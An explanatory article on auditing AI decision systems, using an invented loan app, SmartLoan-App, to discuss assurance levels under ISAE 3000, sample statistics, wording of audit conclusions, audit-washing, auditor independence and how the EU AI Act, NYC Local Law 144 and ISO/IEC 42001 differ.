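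Tests of controls can be part of a reasonable assurance engagement. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to obtain evidence that controls worked if they rely on those controls or can't get enough evidence from other procedures alone. If the criterion is itself about a control, for example that a second employee approves every change to a system prompt, a thorough test of that control provides the most direct evidence. Auditors routinely give reasonable assurance on cloud providers' controls in this way.

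Substantive tests can fall well short of reasonable assurance. If ten SmartLoan-App decisions drawn at random are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 25.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It could be almost anything if the lender picked the ten decisions.

An auditor should state an assurance level for each conclusion and list the evidence for it, rather than apply Compact's rule literally. The rule is a sensible warning that reading a fairness policy can't give reasonable assurance about approval rates. But an auditor who followed it literally would label a weak sample "reasonable" and a year of well-tested change controls "limited".

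### A conclusion for SmartLoan-App

Compact advises auditors to report the scope, criteria and period, and to disclose restrictions such as a lack of access to training data. It offers no sample wording. With invented figures, the conclusion of a reasonable assurance report on SmartLoan-App could read:

> SmartLoan-App version 3.2 made 48,000 automatic loan decisions from 1 January to 30 June 2026. In our opinion, it met criteria A and B in that period in all material respects. It did not meet criterion C. Criterion A requires that changing only the stated gender alter fewer than 1 per cent of decisions. We resubmitted 300 of the 48,000 applications, chosen at random, with the gender changed, and no decision changed. The upper bound is 0.99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Criterion B requires that approval rates for men and women differ by no more than 5 percentage points. Across all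 48,000 decisions, the app approved 61.0 per cent of men and 57.5 per cent of women, a difference of 3.5 points. Criterion C requires that the app not automatically approve applicants whose true figures would lead to rejection or manual review. Two testers with an applicant's access submitted 100 such applications with understated expenses, and the app approved 65. We tested the controls over model changes and compared daily records of the model file's hash with the version we tested. No other version was in use. We did not examine decisions by staff, differences by age or ethnicity, or whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Our conclusion does not cover later versions or applications received after 30 June 2026.

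Each kind of evidence supports a different part of this conclusion. The auditor ran her tests on a few days in July, and only the change controls and hash records let her apply the results to the previous six months. The result for criterion B needs no upper bound because she counted every decision. Under criterion C, the 65 approvals prove a failure, but they don't show how many real applicants lie about their expenses.

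A marketing summary such as "Independent auditors confirm that SmartLoan-App is fair" would claim more than the auditor confirmed. The app could meet Criterion A even if career breaks or other proxies lowered women's scores. Criterion B compares approval rates, so it does not show whether the app wrongly rejects more women than men. The auditor did not test for bias by age or ethnicity, and the word "is" puts no end date on the claim. "The audit found no evidence of bias" is a subtler overclaim, since an auditor who never looked for bias could write the same sentence.

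Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can refuse a criterion as vague as "fair". The standard's requirements for criteria closely resemble GAO's, so someone has to define fairness first. If a lender defines it but withholds data the auditor needs, the auditor has to qualify her conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw, depending on how serious the restriction is.

Reports with many criteria need another precaution. Suppose an auditor tests ten criteria like A, and the true rate sits exactly at the limit for each. With 95 per cent confidence on each and independent samples, her chance of wrongly passing at least one is

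$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, an auditor can use 99.5 per cent confidence for each criterion. She then needs 528 clean tests per criterion, instead of 299, to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. Otherwise, the report should say that the confidence level applies to each result separately.

### When an audit lends false credibility

Few people who see a lender claim it passed an audit will read what the audit excluded. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that inadequate audits can do harm by giving a company credit for work it hasn't done. It calls this audit-washing, after greenwashing. An audit like this is worse than none because it discourages customers and regulators from asking further questions.

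One of its examples is the privacy assessments that American companies had to obtain under settlements with the Federal Trade Commission. Assessors measure a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services several times during the same period.

Meta's civil rights audit, which ended in 2020, is harder for critics to dismiss as cover for the company, because the outside auditors published an 89-page report that sharply criticised Meta. But Meta had not committed to carrying out their recommendations and said afterwards that it would not make every change. The German Marshall Fund concludes that the audit lacked predetermined standards and any way of enforcing its findings, and better testing would not have provided either.

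Supporters of audits can reply that these are arguments for common standards and fuller disclosure. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, summarise a proposal by Lam and colleagues with four requirements:

- the audit uses a standard set of criteria that anyone can read;
- it measures compliance with, or gives assurance against, an outside framework such as the AI Act;
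- the auditors have proper training and accreditation;
- they publish at least a limited version of the results.

Public criteria would prevent SmartLoan from quietly choosing a generous limit, and a published report would let a journalist compare the advertisement with the exclusions. Both would reduce audit-washing, but an auditor could still review only policies when the claim is about the model's decisions. Standards therefore also need to specify which claims require tests of behaviour and how many tests each requires.

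A reader can detect much of the problem by asking the German Marshall Fund's basic questions about who did the audit, what they examined, why and how. The 2022 Dutch audit does well on these questions because the Court published its framework, its method and the bias it could not rule out. The statement that an algorithm "meets all the basic requirements" can still mislead someone who sees only the headline.

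### Skills and independence

Compact asks whether IT auditors can do this work alone or need data scientists and lawyers. In the SmartLoan audit, one person could probably review the access controls, but few people could also judge whether 300 resubmitted applications are a valid sample, attack the app's verification step and decide which differences in treatment between applicants the law permits. ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to use an expert's work, but she must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity and remains responsible for the conclusion. She therefore needs to know enough statistics to notice if a data scientist counts ten versions of one question as ten tests.

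Public audit offices are more independent than most auditors because the organisations they audit don't choose or pay them. Brand and colleagues point out that these offices developed their current standards without AI in mind. They propose a framework that covers a system's whole life and includes separate guidance for language models. They would also treat bias and robustness as separate subjects, whereas the Dutch framework places both under "model and data".

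A private auditor depends on fees from the company she examines. She also loses independence if she helps design the fairness tests and later judges whether they are adequate. Her audit firm can assign the design and the judging to different teams, but a reader of the report can't check how separate the teams are. The report should disclose who commissioned the audit and what other work the firm does for the client.

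Some authors also use "adversarial audit" for an audit by an independent outsider, as opposed to one that auditors carry out with the developers. The outsider may never attack the system, so auditors who use the term in a report should state whether it describes their relationship with the company or the kind of test they ran.

### Which rules require tests of behaviour

In October 2026, the rules on AI audits still differ widely in what they ask for.

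| Rule or framework | Who does the checking | Behaviour or process |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider itself in many cases, including credit scoring | Both: the provider must test the system against measures and thresholds fixed beforehand, and document how it manages risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Both, including adversarial tests |
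| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Behaviour, but only selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity |
| Dutch Court of Audit's framework | The Court, or an organisation that uses the framework itself | Mainly process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Process |

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Outside bodies carry it out only in certain cases, which do not normally include credit scoring. SmartLoan could therefore meet this requirement through self-assessment, and an independent audit would be voluntary or a response to some other demand.

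The harmonised standards that auditors were awaiting in 2025 are meant to make the Act's general requirements specific enough for an assessor to check. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Credit scoring falls under the earlier date.

The postponement gives SmartLoan time to start keeping the records an auditor will need. An auditor in 2027 cannot recreate the model file, the original replies from data providers or the reasons for manual decisions if SmartLoan does not save them in 2026.
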